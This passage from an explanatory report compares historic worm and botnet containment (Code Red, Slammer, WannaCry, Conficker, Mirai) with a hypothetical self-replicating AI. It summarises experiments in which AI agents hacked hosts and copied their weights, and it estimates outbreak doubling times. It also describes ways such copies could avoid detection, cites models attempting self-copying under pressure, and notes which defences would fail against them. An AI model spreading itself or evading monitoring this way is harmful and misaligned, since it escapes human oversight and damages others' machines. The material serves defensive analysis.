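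Density would then affect the outbreak's size much more than its speed. An unchecked outbreak that doubled every 54 minutes would take about 12 hours to grow 10,000-fold and 18 hours to grow a millionfold.

Real lists would help less than this. They go out of date as owners patch machines and addresses change, and a record of an open service rarely includes the machine's memory or GPU. The copies would also have to divide the list among themselves to avoid attacking the same machines. The search would slow down again as the outbreak used up the easy entries. Still, a good list could remove much of the early delay, so a low density of usable hosts is less reassuring than the table suggests.

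### Traffic, GPUs and easy targets

In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts not involved in the experiment doubt that such an AI could spread unnoticed, because moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic. Sending 119 gigabytes in half an hour would take up more than half of a one-gigabit connection, which would be hard for a network administrator in an ordinary office to miss.

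Air and colleagues agree that detection is possible in principle, since a replicator also scans the network and puts unusual loads on GPUs. But they note that companies working with AI move large models around all the time, and that these companies are the most likely to have suitable GPUs. The agents they tested used several transfer methods and set up each copy differently. Some downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, which would look much like an ordinary user's download and avoid any large transfer between the two infected machines.

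They also compare the 30 to 60 minutes that each replication took with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion. The comparison is a little unfair to defenders, because the median describes a single victim. In an outbreak with thousands of victims, the quickest would probably notice within hours and could warn the others, who would still need time to act. With 10,000 usable hosts and a doubling time of nine and a half hours, the AI would hold half of them after a little over five days.

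The shortage of GPUs is a stronger objection. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself because of the resources it would need. Air and colleagues accept that few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs, but they expect the number of possible targets to grow as capable models shrink and more companies install GPUs. Their results give some support to the idea that capable models are shrinking. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded at least as often as Qwen3.5-122B-A10B while needing one datacentre GPU instead of two.

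The targets were also much easier than most real ones. They had no web application firewall, no limit on repeated attempts and no intrusion detection, and each application contained a login for the machine it ran on, which real applications rarely do. Air and colleagues reply that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that AI is getting better at break-ins. The attack on Hugging Face two months later supports their point about break-ins, but it took a large group of agents and previously unknown weaknesses. The 54 minutes is therefore probably far too short an estimate for a well-defended host.

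The experiment also doesn't measure whether an AI would try to spread without instructions. Air and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a newer test of this kind, in which an automated process keeps shutting down the agent's services to free up resources. By the end of 2025, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. Watkins thinks the more realistic worry for now is criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks. A criminal could supply both the instruction to spread and a list of targets, so the lack of either would not slow the outbreak.

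Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding GPU servers that are both reachable and exploitable. In the model, search is the main bottleneck when there are fewer than about 130,000 usable hosts. The 175,000 exposed Ollama hosts and 230,000 Ray servers both exceed that number, but not all of them are usable. If only one in ten of the Ray servers were usable, there would be 23,000, and a random search would take more than five hours for each new copy.

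## What has stopped outbreaks that were already under way?

In the model used so far, each infected machine infects *R* = *sV*/(*N*δ) others. Defenders can therefore lower the contact rate *s*, reduce the number of vulnerable devices *V*, or raise the removal rate δ. They have tried all three, but sometimes at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which one worked.

### Blocking machines or blocking the worm

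Patching was far too slow to stop Code Red, since most infected hosts took 16 days to remove the flaw. Network filters can act sooner because they block the worm's traffic without fixing the flaw. The standard model of how fast they must be comes from *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003), which simulated two kinds of filter against a worm like Code Red.

Moore and colleagues simulated two ways of containing a worm. An address filter drops all traffic from machines known to be infected. A content filter drops any message containing a recognisable piece of the worm, whichever machine sent it. The simulated worm had 360,000 vulnerable hosts and made ten random attempts per second from each infected one, so the number of infections doubled every 14 minutes. At first, the researchers assumed that every host on the internet applied the filter as soon as a warning arrived.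 They counted a filter as fully effective if it kept infections to 1 per cent of vulnerable hosts after 24 hours in at least 95 per cent of runs.

Address filtering met this standard only if each infected host was on the blocklist within 20 minutes. A host that stays unblocked for a time τ infects about *K*τ others, where *K* is the growth rate. That number is less than one when τ is below 1/*K*, which is 20 minutes for this worm. This is the epidemic threshold again, with blocking in place of cleaning. Moore and colleagues write that with any longer delay the worm would eventually infect every vulnerable host. But the standard epidemic formula gives a lower total just above the threshold, of nearly 60 per cent for a delay of 30 minutes.

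Content filtering allowed two hours to respond. One detection is enough to protect everybody against every copy, so the outbreak stops at whatever size it has reached. An average worm would need about 2.7 hours to grow from one host to 3,600, or 1 per cent, but some worms spread faster at first by chance, so the filter has to be ready sooner. If a worm changes its form with every copy, each copy needs its own signature, and content filtering becomes no better than blocking addresses.

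Faster worms leave much less time:

| Attempts per second | Doubling time | Deadline for blocking addresses | Deadline for filtering content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | 83 seconds | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | 8 seconds | about 12 seconds (calculated) | 2 minutes |

The deadlines in the top row keep infections to 1 per cent, and the simulated ones below it to about 10 per cent. (The paper attaches the 18 minutes to 10 per cent in one place and to 1 per cent in another, but the growth formula fits 10 per cent.)

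The deadlines shrink because an outbreak's size depends on how many times it has doubled. Addresses have to be blocked within about 1.4 doubling times. For Slammer, which doubled every 8.5 seconds, that is about 12 seconds. A content filter would have had about 80 seconds before the worm had infected 1 per cent of its victims. No human operator could have noticed the worm, worked out a signature and distributed it in that time, so Moore and colleagues concluded that containment would have to be automatic.

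### How many networks must take part

Running a filter everywhere is unrealistic, so Moore and colleagues also simulated partial coverage. They took a map of the internet's 11,582 separately run networks from the morning of the Code Red outbreak, placed 338,652 of the worm's real victims on it, and worked out which networks the traffic between those victims would cross. All the filters screened traffic for the worm's content and started after two hours.

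Filters at the edges of customer networks contained the worm poorly. Even when three quarters of the networks had them, the worm infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable hosts within a day. Filters at large internet providers worked much better because those providers also carry other networks' traffic. When the 20 largest providers used filters, the worm infected a minority of hosts, and when the 40 largest did, it infected less than 5 per cent.

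The 40 largest providers covered about 98 per cent of the routes between vulnerable machines. If those routes were filtered and the other 2 per cent were spread evenly, *K* would fall to about a fiftieth of its value and the doubling time would rise from 14 minutes to more than 11 hours, which is enough to contain a worm like Code Red for a day. But a worm that made 100 attempts per second still infected at least 18 per cent of hosts in a day when the 100 largest providers all filtered it, however quickly they reacted, because it could spread through the few routes left open.

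### Closing a port

The filters used in the real outbreaks of 2001 to 2003 were much cruder. Network operators mostly blocked a port, the number in each message that identifies which program on the receiving machine should handle it. Code Red used the same port as ordinary web traffic, so an organisation that blocked incoming traffic on that port also cut visitors off from its own website. Some operators used a feature of Cisco's routers to drop only requests containing the worm's text. Moore and colleagues judge that these measures protected parts of the internet but did not halt the worm.

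Slammer was easier to filter, since few organisations needed outsiders to reach the port it used. Operators blocked the port widely within hours, which relieved the congested networks. But Slammer had infected 90 per cent of its victims in about ten minutes. It had run out of machines before the filters lowered its contact rate, so they cannot have done much to end its growth.

Blaster, which began spreading through a Windows flaw on 11 August 2003, grew more slowly and gave internet providers more time to respond. Many of them blocked the port it used, which was used mainly within local networks. This kept the worm from reaching many home computers, although an infected laptop could still carry it past an office firewall. Owners were also patching and cleaning their machines in the same weeks, so Blaster's decline can't be credited to the filters alone.

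### Limiting new connections

Unlike a filter, a rate limit doesn't need to recognise the worm, because it slows any program that contacts many unfamiliar machines. In 2002, Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard proposed limiting how often each computer can open connections to machines it has not recently contacted. Ordinary programs seldom open such connections quickly, so the limit would rarely interfere with them. Moore and colleagues estimated that the limit could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten if every computer had it, though the worm would still spread exponentially.

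For very fast worms the gain could be larger. If each infected machine had contacted only one new address per second, Slammer, with 75,000 vulnerable machines to infect, would have doubled every 11 hours instead of every ten seconds. If owners had also cleaned infected machines after a day on average, *R* would have been about 1.5 and the worm would have doubled every 33 hours. The outbreak would still have grown, but slowly enough for people to fight it by hand.

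Limits on individual machines achieve little until nearly every machine has one. If nine machines in ten had the limit, the rest would still make 4,000 attempts per second each, and Slammer would double every 100 seconds. Malware that controls a machine may also be able to switch its limit off. A limit in a provider's router avoids both problems, because it covers every machine whose traffic passes through the router and malware on those machines cannot reach it. The router's limit does not affect infections between two machines behind the same router.

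A program called LaBrea slowed worms by answering their attempts to connect to unused addresses, then holding the connections open and idle so that part of the worm was stuck waiting. This could work against Code Red, which waited for responses, but not against Slammer, which didn't. Moore and colleagues doubted that the method would do much even under ideal conditions.

### WannaCry's kill switch

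WannaCry, a worm that encrypted victims' files for ransom, began spreading on the morning of 12 May 2017 using a leaked American exploit. Hospitals in England had to cancel appointments, and Europol soon reported more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries.

Before doing anything else on a new machine, the WannaCry worm tried to contact a website at a long, meaningless domain name that nobody had registered. If the site responded, the worm quit. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the name in the code on the afternoon the attack began and registered it to count infected machines. He found out only later that this had stopped the worm. Halstead and Righetti call the kill switch accidental and say the attack was halted seven hours after it started. The check may have been meant to detect researchers' test systems, which often respond to any domain name.

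Registering the name cut the contact rate to zero for new copies that could reach the site. It did not patch any computers or recover any files. Machines stayed at risk if they could not reach the site, for example because a company's network allowed web access only through an intermediary. People also soon released variants that did not check for the site.

There is unusually strong evidence that the kill switch worked, because the code shows exactly why a copy would stop and the effect was immediate. Microsoft also released an emergency patch for old versions of Windows, but not enough owners could have installed it within a few hours to produce that effect.

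The number of infections the domain prevented is much less certain. Counting the connections it went on receiving long afterwards would overstate the number, because the same computer could connect many times and some of those computers would have received the patch before the worm did any damage. Extending the early growth curve would also overstate it, because the worm would have begun to run out of unpatched machines. Halstead and Righetti instead estimate the damage in money, putting WannaCry's actual cost at about $1 billion. They think worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could plausibly have caused damage on the order of $100 billion.

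### Seizing control servers

Unlike WannaCry, which needed no instructions to spread, most botnets take instructions from servers that police can seize. After a seizure, the devices are still infected and vulnerable, but the operators can no longer use them. If the server also helps infect new devices, as Mirai's did, seizing it lowers the contact rate as well.

The largest recent attempt took place on 19 March 2026, when the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets of IoT devices, including Aisuru and Kimwolf. The four had infected more than three million devices, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*.

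The best before-and-after record covers only Aisuru, and it counts attack commands rather than infected devices. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* reports that the security company had been receiving the botnet's commands since February. Bitsight recorded about 1,559 attack commands a day before the operation and none the day after it. The company had lost its connection to the botnet, so it may have missed some commands. After it regained the connection on 15 April, it recorded an average of 521 a day, a third of the earlier level. The timing still makes it very likely that the seizure caused the drop.

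Aisuru's operators tried hard to recover. In the week of 24 March, Bitsight saw 123 new addresses for control servers, up from an average of 31 a week. Later the botnet used about one active server at a time. In late June, its operators began using infected devices to search home networks for others with an open maintenance service, as Kimwolf was also doing. The software they installed on these devices looks up its control servers in records on the Ethereum blockchain, which no domain registrar can suspend.

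FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* reports that the operators had sometimes restored their servers within hours of earlier disruptions. The same company's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) describes a new botnet that appeared just as the March operation became public. Anyone could still take over the vulnerable devices. Arresting the operators at least removes experienced people. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of running Kimwolf, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

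Other operations in 2026 targeted the tools that botnets depend on. In July, the FBI and Google took down NetNut, a proxy network that *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) links to Mirai variants. In August, American authorities seized the domains of two Chinese hacking platforms. One of them, QScan, searched for IoT devices and infected them automatically, according to *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* (Greig, 2026), so the seizure should have directly cut the rate of new infections. There are no known public infection counts from before and after either operation.

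### Botnets without a central server

The Sality botnet lasted 23 years partly because it had no central server to seize. Its infected Windows machines kept lists of one another and passed instructions along. According to Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, the security company CrowdStrike exploited those lists on 31 August 2026 to make the network permanently cut off the infected machines, which disappeared from the operator's view. Police seized Sality's domains at the same time.

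Sality infected more than 11 million devices over its lifetime, according to Kapko. The far smaller figure in TechRadar's *A botnet running for 23 years with over 15,000 endpoints* probably refers to the machines still in the botnet at the end. If so, nearly all of the infections had ended for other reasons before the operation. CrowdStrike considers the botnet beyond recovery. The malware was still on the machines, however, and internet providers were left to help their customers remove it.

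One version of PlugX, a Chinese spying program, kept spreading after its operators abandoned its control server. It copied itself to USB drives and from there to other Windows computers, so losing the server could not have slowed it. According to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*, the operators probably gave up on managing the worm because it had spread so widely. The French company Sekoia later took over the server's address and could watch infected machines connect to it.

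*Unplugging PlugX* (Aime and Meslay, 2024) counted 90,000 to 100,000 IP addresses a day and 2.5 million over six months. PlugX does not give each computer an identifier, so the six-month total is a poor measure of how many computers were infected. About 100,000 computers that each changed address roughly once a week would produce the same total.

### Deleting malware remotely

Someone who controls a botnet's server can often command the malware to delete itself, which directly raises the removal rate.

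In 2021, police removed the Emotet botnet from infected computers on a large scale. Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. Authorities in eight countries took over its servers in January and used them in April to send an update that uninstalled the malware. Emotet was back by November, rebuilt with the help of another botnet called TrickBot. The clean-up had removed existing infections but hadn't stopped people from opening the attachments that caused them.

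With PlugX, Sekoia and the French police offered the same service to other governments. Of the 34 countries that asked for data on their infections, ten went on to delete the malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 59,475 deletion commands were sent to 5,539 addresses. In the United States, the FBI removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. Even if those addresses and the US machines do not overlap, together they equal only about a tenth of the addresses that Sekoia had been seeing in a day. An infected USB drive that was not plugged in during the cleanup could also reinfect a computer later.

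Chinese state hackers hid their traffic using the KV-botnet, which consisted mostly of old office routers and firewalls that no longer received patches. In December 2023, the FBI took control of hundreds of the routers, deleted the malware and changed settings that it used to communicate, SecurityWeek reports. The FBI had first tested the procedure on the same router models, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Disrupts Botnet People's Republic of China Used to Conceal Hacking*.

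Lumen's *KV-botnet* uses the telecoms company's traffic records to describe how the botnet's operators responded after their malware was deleted. Deleting it had not repaired the flaw, so between 8 and 11 December the operators contacted 3,045 devices to try to reinfect them. These included 2,158 firewalls from one Netgear model line, a third of all the firewalls in that line that were online. Lumen blocked traffic to the operators' old control servers on 12 and 13 December and to the replacements in January, and saw no new ones that month.

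The FBI and Lumen both helped stop the main part of the botnet. If its servers had not been blocked, the operators might have regained control of many of the routers. Another part, which scanned for targets, shrank from about 1,500 devices to 650 by mid-January. Lumen suspects that the FBI did not act against that part, so it probably shrank because the servers were blocked and the operators were busy elsewhere.

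| Operation | Before | After | Quantity changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV-botnet's scanning devices, 2023–24 | about 1,500 devices | about 650 | Contact rate, through blocked servers |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | 90,000 to 100,000 addresses a day | No known public count | Removal rate |
| Aisuru, March 2026 | 1,559 attack commands a day | None at first, then 521 | Mainly the operators' control |
| Sality, August 2026 | over 15,000 machines | Cut off from the operator, still infected | The operator's control |

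Some operations have also changed the device so that the intruder cannot easily return. In April 2026, the FBI did this to thousands of American home and office routers that Russian military intelligence had been using to collect passwords. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reports that the owners did not know in advance. Such a change lowers *V* as well as raising the removal rate.

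### Worms against worms

Software that can delete malware and install a patch remotely could in principle spread by itself and repair a whole network. Somebody tried this in August 2003, a week after the Blaster worm appeared. The Welchia worm entered Windows computers through the same flaw as Blaster, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computers.

Welchia patched computers, which raised the removal rate and lowered *V*, as its author presumably intended, but it also caused serious disruption. Each copy sent out a flood of test messages to find machines that were switched on, and this traffic overwhelmed company networks, including Air Canada's, where it disrupted check-in. Every repaired computer had to download the patch over the same crowded connections. The worm also restarted machines without checking whether they were in use, and nobody had tested the patch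 with the software on those machines.

The growth formula suggests that a better-written counter-worm would have much the same problem. If it spreads at the same rate as the original but starts ten doubling times later, it will have infected only about a thousandth as many machines. It can catch up only when the original has run out of new machines, and by then most of the damage may be done. To overtake it sooner, the counter-worm has to search faster, which creates even more traffic. It is also unclear whether Welchia caused Blaster's decline, because filtering and ordinary patching were under way at the same time.

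The FBI's operations avoid most of this harm. The FBI sends commands only to machines it knows are infected, so it doesn't need to scan, and it can test the commands in advance and stop if something goes wrong. But the process is slow. Removing PlugX from those 4,258 American computers and networks took nine warrants, the first in August 2024 and the last running until 3 January 2025.

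## What has reduced the number of vulnerable devices over the years?

Changes to ordinary products have protected far more machines than the FBI's clean-ups, which reached a few thousand at a time. These changes probably help explain why large worms became rare after 2004.

### Why the classic worms became rare

From 1998 to 2005, lone hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems, according to Halstead and Righetti. These worms declined abruptly. The security company Symantec ranks malicious programs from one to five, with higher numbers for those that do more damage and are harder to contain. ASIS International (2006) reports that the number of category-three worms fell from 32 in 2004 to six in 2005.

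After Sasser, a worm that spread through Windows computers in spring 2004, attackers still had several more Windows flaws they could exploit over a network without any action by the user. Seltzer (2006), in *The End of the Worm Era*, notes that malware exploiting each one soon appeared, but none of the flaws led to a significant worm.

Several defences improved around this time. In August 2004, Microsoft released Windows XP Service Pack 2 (SP2), a free update that turned on a firewall by default and added memory protections, which make it harder for an attacker to use a programming error to take control of a computer. More people let Windows install patches automatically. Home routers, which normally drop incoming messages that no computer behind them requested, also became common.

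Microsoft's removal tool, which deletes common malware from Windows computers, provides some evidence of SP2's effect. In March 2006, only 3 per cent of its removals were on SP2 computers, compared with 63 per cent on older versions of XP. Nearly all new PCs had come with SP2 for some time, so its small share was not due to a lack of users. *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) reports an even clearer pattern for the 2003 Blaster worm, with 79 per cent of removals on the original XP, 21 per cent on Service Pack 1 and almost none on SP2. But SP2 included the patch for Blaster's flaw as well as the firewall, so these figures cannot separate their effects.

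A flaw found in 2008 is a better test of the firewall, because SP2 did not include a patch for it. eWeek's *Are We Ready for the Windows Server Worm?* explains that an unpatched SP2 computer was open to attack only if its firewall was off or it shared files or printers. If the firewall was on and the computer was sharing, only machines on the networks it shared with could attack it. The firewall therefore lowered the density of devices that an attacker on the internet could exploit, even though the flaw was still there.

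SP2 cannot explain the whole decline. Many computers still lacked it when a similar flaw appeared in 2005, yet no worm on Blaster's scale followed. That flaw was most dangerous on Windows 2000, which limited the number of targets. Home routers may also have helped, because they protect computers running any version of Windows. In Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20*, the security researcher Steven Bellovin credits both routers and personal firewalls. There is no known measurement of how many infections the routers prevented.

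A later comparison shows the effect of updates more clearly. SP2 and its successor, SP3, both had the firewall on by default, but Microsoft stopped patching SP2 in 2010. Microsoft found that the infection rate over the next two years was 66 per cent higher on SP2 than on SP3. Some of that gap may have arisen because people who ignored a free upgrade were careless in other ways too.

The evidence for memory protections is weaker. Rains reports in *The Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* that in early 2007 the infection rate, measured by how many computers the removal tool cleaned, was 60 per cent lower for Windows Vista than for XP SP2. Both had a firewall and automatic updates, and Vista had stronger memory protections. But Vista also had other new security features, and criminals had less reason to write malware for it because few people used it yet.

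Criminals' motives also changed. Philip Porras of the research organisation SRI International says in Scientific American's *What Conficker Reveals about Internet Crime* that hackers in the early 2000s used worms to gain recognition, because there was no good way to make money from them. Later, criminals wanted to steal passwords or rent out infected computers, which is easier if nobody notices. By late 2006, Microsoft had cleaned 5.7 million computers, and 62 per cent of them had contained programs that gave an outsider hidden control, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Backdoor Trojans significant and tangible threat to Windows users*.

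Email worms help to separate the effect of attackers' changing motives from that of better defences, because firewalls and routers don't stop people from opening attachments. Rains reports that these worms fell from 95 per cent of the malware Microsoft detected in email in the first half of 2006 to 49 per cent in the second half. Firewalls cannot explain that fall, but better email filters might. Part of the fall in share also came from a rise in other attacks, such as messages that trick people into revealing passwords.

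The Mirai botnet is good evidence that worms had declined partly because fewer devices were exposed, and not only because attackers' motives had changed. Once millions of cheap devices accepted remote logins from the internet, private individuals again built malware that spread itself on a large scale. Firewalls and routers probably did most to stop worms from spreading between PCs at random, but fewer people also tried to spread them as criminals turned to less conspicuous attacks. Nobody has measured how much each change contributed.

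### Conficker

Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, was the main exception to the decline. It used the 2008 flaw described above, which Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier, but about a third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. On 29 December 2008, the worm's operators released a version that could also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords, so a firewall facing the internet was no longer enough protection. Scientific American gives an estimate of 10 million infected computers.

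Like Torpig, Conficker calculated new domain names for its control servers, 250 of them a day. Because the operators had to register only one of those names, defenders had to block them all. In late January, Microsoft, domain registries, antivirus companies and academics formed the Conficker Working Group to block the names. They mostly succeeded, but two small errors in March let the operators update part of the botnet. The new version generated 50,000 names a day and could also pass updates directly between infected machines. In April the operators began using it to sell fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and nearly a million people bought the software.

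The group had cut most of the botnet off from its operators, but the machines stayed infected and the worm kept spreading. More than five million computers were still infected in January 2011, and the group considered not cleaning them up its biggest failure.

In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) studied what happened to those machines, using sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014. To limit double counting, they counted the addresses active in an average hour, then divided by each country's number of broadband subscribers. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, two years after the patch, at 0.01 per cent to over 1 per cent of subscribers, depending on the country. They then fell by a roughly constant percentage each week, with a median decline across 62 countries of 37 per cent a year.

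That rate fits the worldwide totals fairly well. It would have cut five million infections in January 2011 to about 900,000 by September 2014, when nearly a million machines were still infected.

Seven of the countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national programmes that told internet providers about infected customers and helped people clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on Conficker's growth, peak or decline. If the programmes had made no difference to the rate of decline, countries with and without them would still have differed at least this much by chance about half the time (p = 0.54). With only seven such countries, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Providers may also have ignored Conficker because its operators had lost control of it.

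Ignoring Conficker was probably a mistake. Of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a later and more dangerous botnet, 15 per cent also appeared in the Conficker records. Address changes could have inflated that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still gave 6 per cent. Both figures are high for two infections that each affected a small share of the internet, and they suggest that neglected machines tend to have several problems at once.

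Software piracy and general technological development predicted differences between countries much better, together explaining 78 per cent of the variation in peak infections per user of a vulnerable Windows version. With development held equal, countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates because they feared an update would disable their copy. This is a correlation between countries, so wealth or other differences may explain part of it, but like the SP2 comparison, it suggests that updates matter.

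### Quarantine and warnings

Internet providers can identify and contact a device's owner, which the manufacturer usually cannot do. They also serve many of the people whose devices get infected. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) report in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* that more than four fifths of the addresses infected with Mirai belonged to consumer broadband networks.

Çetin and colleagues tested two kinds of notice with a medium-sized European internet provider. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to three groups. The provider quarantined 40 customers, who could reach only 41 approved websites and were redirected from any other page to instructions for removing the infection. It emailed the instructions to another 40 and sent the remaining 43 no notice for two weeks. Quarantined customers could release themselves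 by describing on a form what they had done.

After 14 days, 92 per cent of the quarantined customers were free of the infection, compared with 77 per cent of those who got an email and 74 per cent of those who got no notice. The email made no detectable difference, but quarantine cut the median duration of infection from 66 hours to 26.

If infections ended at a constant rate, that shorter duration would cut the reproduction number *R* by about 60 per cent. The real effect on an outbreak would be much smaller, because the duration was measured only from when the provider acted. On a given day, the reports the provider relied on also included only about a tenth of the infected devices that a network telescope detected.

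Customers who received no notice had a high rate of recovery, partly because restarting a device removes Mirai. More than a third of the infections in this group vanished within an hour. In laboratory tests, Mirai reinfected real devices within minutes. Yet only five of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial showed signs of infection again over five months, even though many customers had tried the wrong remedy, such as running antivirus software on a PC to clean a camera. Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for why reinfection was so much rarer among customers than in the laboratory.

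Quarantine can also reduce the number of vulnerable devices before anyone attacks them. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) followed 1,688 customers whose devices ran services that attackers could use to amplify floods of traffic against others. The provider sent notices once a week and had only 100 places in quarantine, so chance largely decided who got which treatment. The problem disappeared for 87 per cent of quarantined customers, 76 per cent of those who received only an email and more than half of those who received nothing. Some of these devices had probably gone offline. About 16 per cent of the customers who got a notice refused to fix the problem because they did not want to change how they used the device.

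Email worked better when it went to professionals. Three weeks after the Heartbleed flaw became public, researchers who had been scanning for it looked up the contacts for about 213,000 servers that were still vulnerable. They randomly divided the contacts into two groups and emailed one on 28 April 2014 and the other on 7 May. After eight days, 39.5 per cent of the first group had begun patching, compared with 26.8 per cent of the group still waiting. The second group caught up after receiving its emails. Contacts counted as having begun if they had fixed at least one server, so the number of vulnerable servers may have fallen by a smaller percentage.

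| Who was responsible | What the researchers measured | No notice | Email | Quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network operators with Heartbleed, 2014 | Began patching within eight days | 27% | 40% | Not tested |
| Customers with Mirai, 2017–18 | Clean after 14 days | 74% | 77% | 92% |
| Customers with exposed services, 2017 | No longer exposed in January 2018 | Over half | 76% | 87% |

The Heartbleed team left embedded devices such as printers and cameras out of its warnings because their owners often had no way to patch them. These devices made up more than half of the vulnerable machines it found. Many warnings also never arrive. In a trial published in 2016, researchers sent 35,832 reports about flawed web applications, and only 5.8 per cent reached someone. Owners who read a report fixed the flaw about 40 per cent of the time.

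*Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* (Noroozian, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) examined four years of data on Mirai-like infections and found fewer at providers that kept their networks cleaner overall. But quarantine takes staff time and annoys customers, while much of the benefit goes to people on other networks, so most providers have little reason to do it.

### Rules for new devices

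Governments have begun to regulate the devices. Since 29 April 2024, British law has banned the sale of consumer devices that share a default password. Makers must also provide a way to report flaws and state how long they will supply security updates, but the law sets no minimum period. The ban addresses the weakness that Mirai first used, but it may do less about services that require no password, like those on most of the TV boxes Kimwolf infected.

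Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, including products already on the market. From 11 December 2027, the Act's main rules will also require new products to have secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale. Makers will normally have to supply security updates for at least five years.

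The United States has no comparable federal law for consumer devices, although California has restricted shared default passwords since 2020. The Federal Communications Commission approved a voluntary security label, the Cyber Trust Mark, in March 2024, but the company chosen to run the scheme withdrew in December 2025. The commission also refuses to approve new equipment on a list of security risks, to which it added consumer routers made abroad in March 2026. This restricts new models based on where they are made, not on whether they have weak passwords, and it does not remove routers already in people's homes.

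No known public study has measured how much any of these rules has reduced the number of vulnerable devices. The main European rules do not apply yet, and a fall in British infections could also come from an internet provider's clean-up or a botnet's collapse. Testing the devices on sale before and after a rule takes effect would be more informative than counting infections, because most devices in use are older than the rule.

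### How long old devices stay

A simple calculation shows how slowly a rule for new products works. Suppose owners replace devices at a constant rate, the average device lasts *L* years, and the total number of devices does not change. If a share *f* of new devices is as weak as the old ones, then after *t* years the number of weak devices, as a share of the original number, is

*f* + (1 − *f*) × e^(−*t*/*L*).

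| Average life | New devices that are still weak | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | None | 67% | 37% | 14% |
| 5 years | One in five | 74% | 49% | 31% |
| 10 years | None | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 10 years | One in five | 85% | 69% | 49% |

The British rules have applied for about two years and seven months. Even if every device sold since then were secure, between 59 and 77 per cent of the weak devices in use when the rules took effect would still be in use, depending on which estimate of average device life is right. For the European rules, the five-year column corresponds to December 2032. If devices last ten years on average and compliance is perfect, a randomly scanning worm would then take only about 1.6 times as long to double the number of infected devices as in 2027.

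People may be slower to replace the computers that pose the most risk. Asghari and colleagues found that in many countries Conficker infections fell more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so people with infected computers were slower than average to replace them. Naraine quotes the security engineer Jose Nazario, who saw the Blaster worm move to new hosts as owners cleaned or switched off the old ones. Some owners had reinstalled Windows from the original disc, which brought the flaw back.

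Growth in the number of devices can make progress look better than it is. If the total doubles in five years and every new device is secure, the vulnerable share halves, even if nobody fixes the old ones. But a worm that scans IPv4 addresses at random slows down only if the number of vulnerable devices falls.

Devices that were secure when new can also become vulnerable once their updates stop. Under the same replacement model, if devices last five years on average, 37 per cent of those in use are more than five years old. If they last ten, the share is 61 per cent. In the ten-year case, a maker could meet the EU's usual five-year minimum for updates and still leave most of its working products without patches. Longer support would help, as would designs that let owners or providers disconnect devices from the internet without losing their basic functions.

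## Would the same measures work against a spreading AI?

Replacing weak devices takes years, so an AI that spread soon would find mostly the same devices that recent botnets used. Unlike the worms of the 2000s, it could change its methods when one failed. But it would also be much larger and slower than those worms, which would give defenders some advantages they did not have against Slammer.

### Measures that lose force

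Patching a single flaw barely lowers the density of vulnerable hosts when an attacker can exploit many others. Measures that protect against many weaknesses at once, such as firewalls and network segmentation, should work better. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) recommends secure default settings, two-factor authentication and thorough logging because they help even when a particular patch arrives late.

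Content filters have a similar problem, because an AI can write a new attack each time. Its weights stay the same from copy to copy, but encryption hides them in transit. A network operator would see only that one machine was sending another a lot of data.

If every copy runs its own model, police have no control server to seize. Seizure would still work against an AI that directed thousands of weak devices from a few GPU hosts. The FBI's remote clean-ups would also be hard to repeat against an AI, because they used commands built into the malware, and an AI's harness doesn't have to include such commands. Internet providers can quarantine infected customers, because quarantine doesn't depend on how the malware works.

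### What size and slowness give defenders

WannaCry's kill switch took effect about seven hours after the attack began. In that time, an AI that doubled every 54 minutes would grow about 220-fold, while one that doubled every nine and a half hours would not yet have doubled. If spread on cheap devices is measured in days, as Zhou and Freeman expect, people would have time to investigate and agree on a response.

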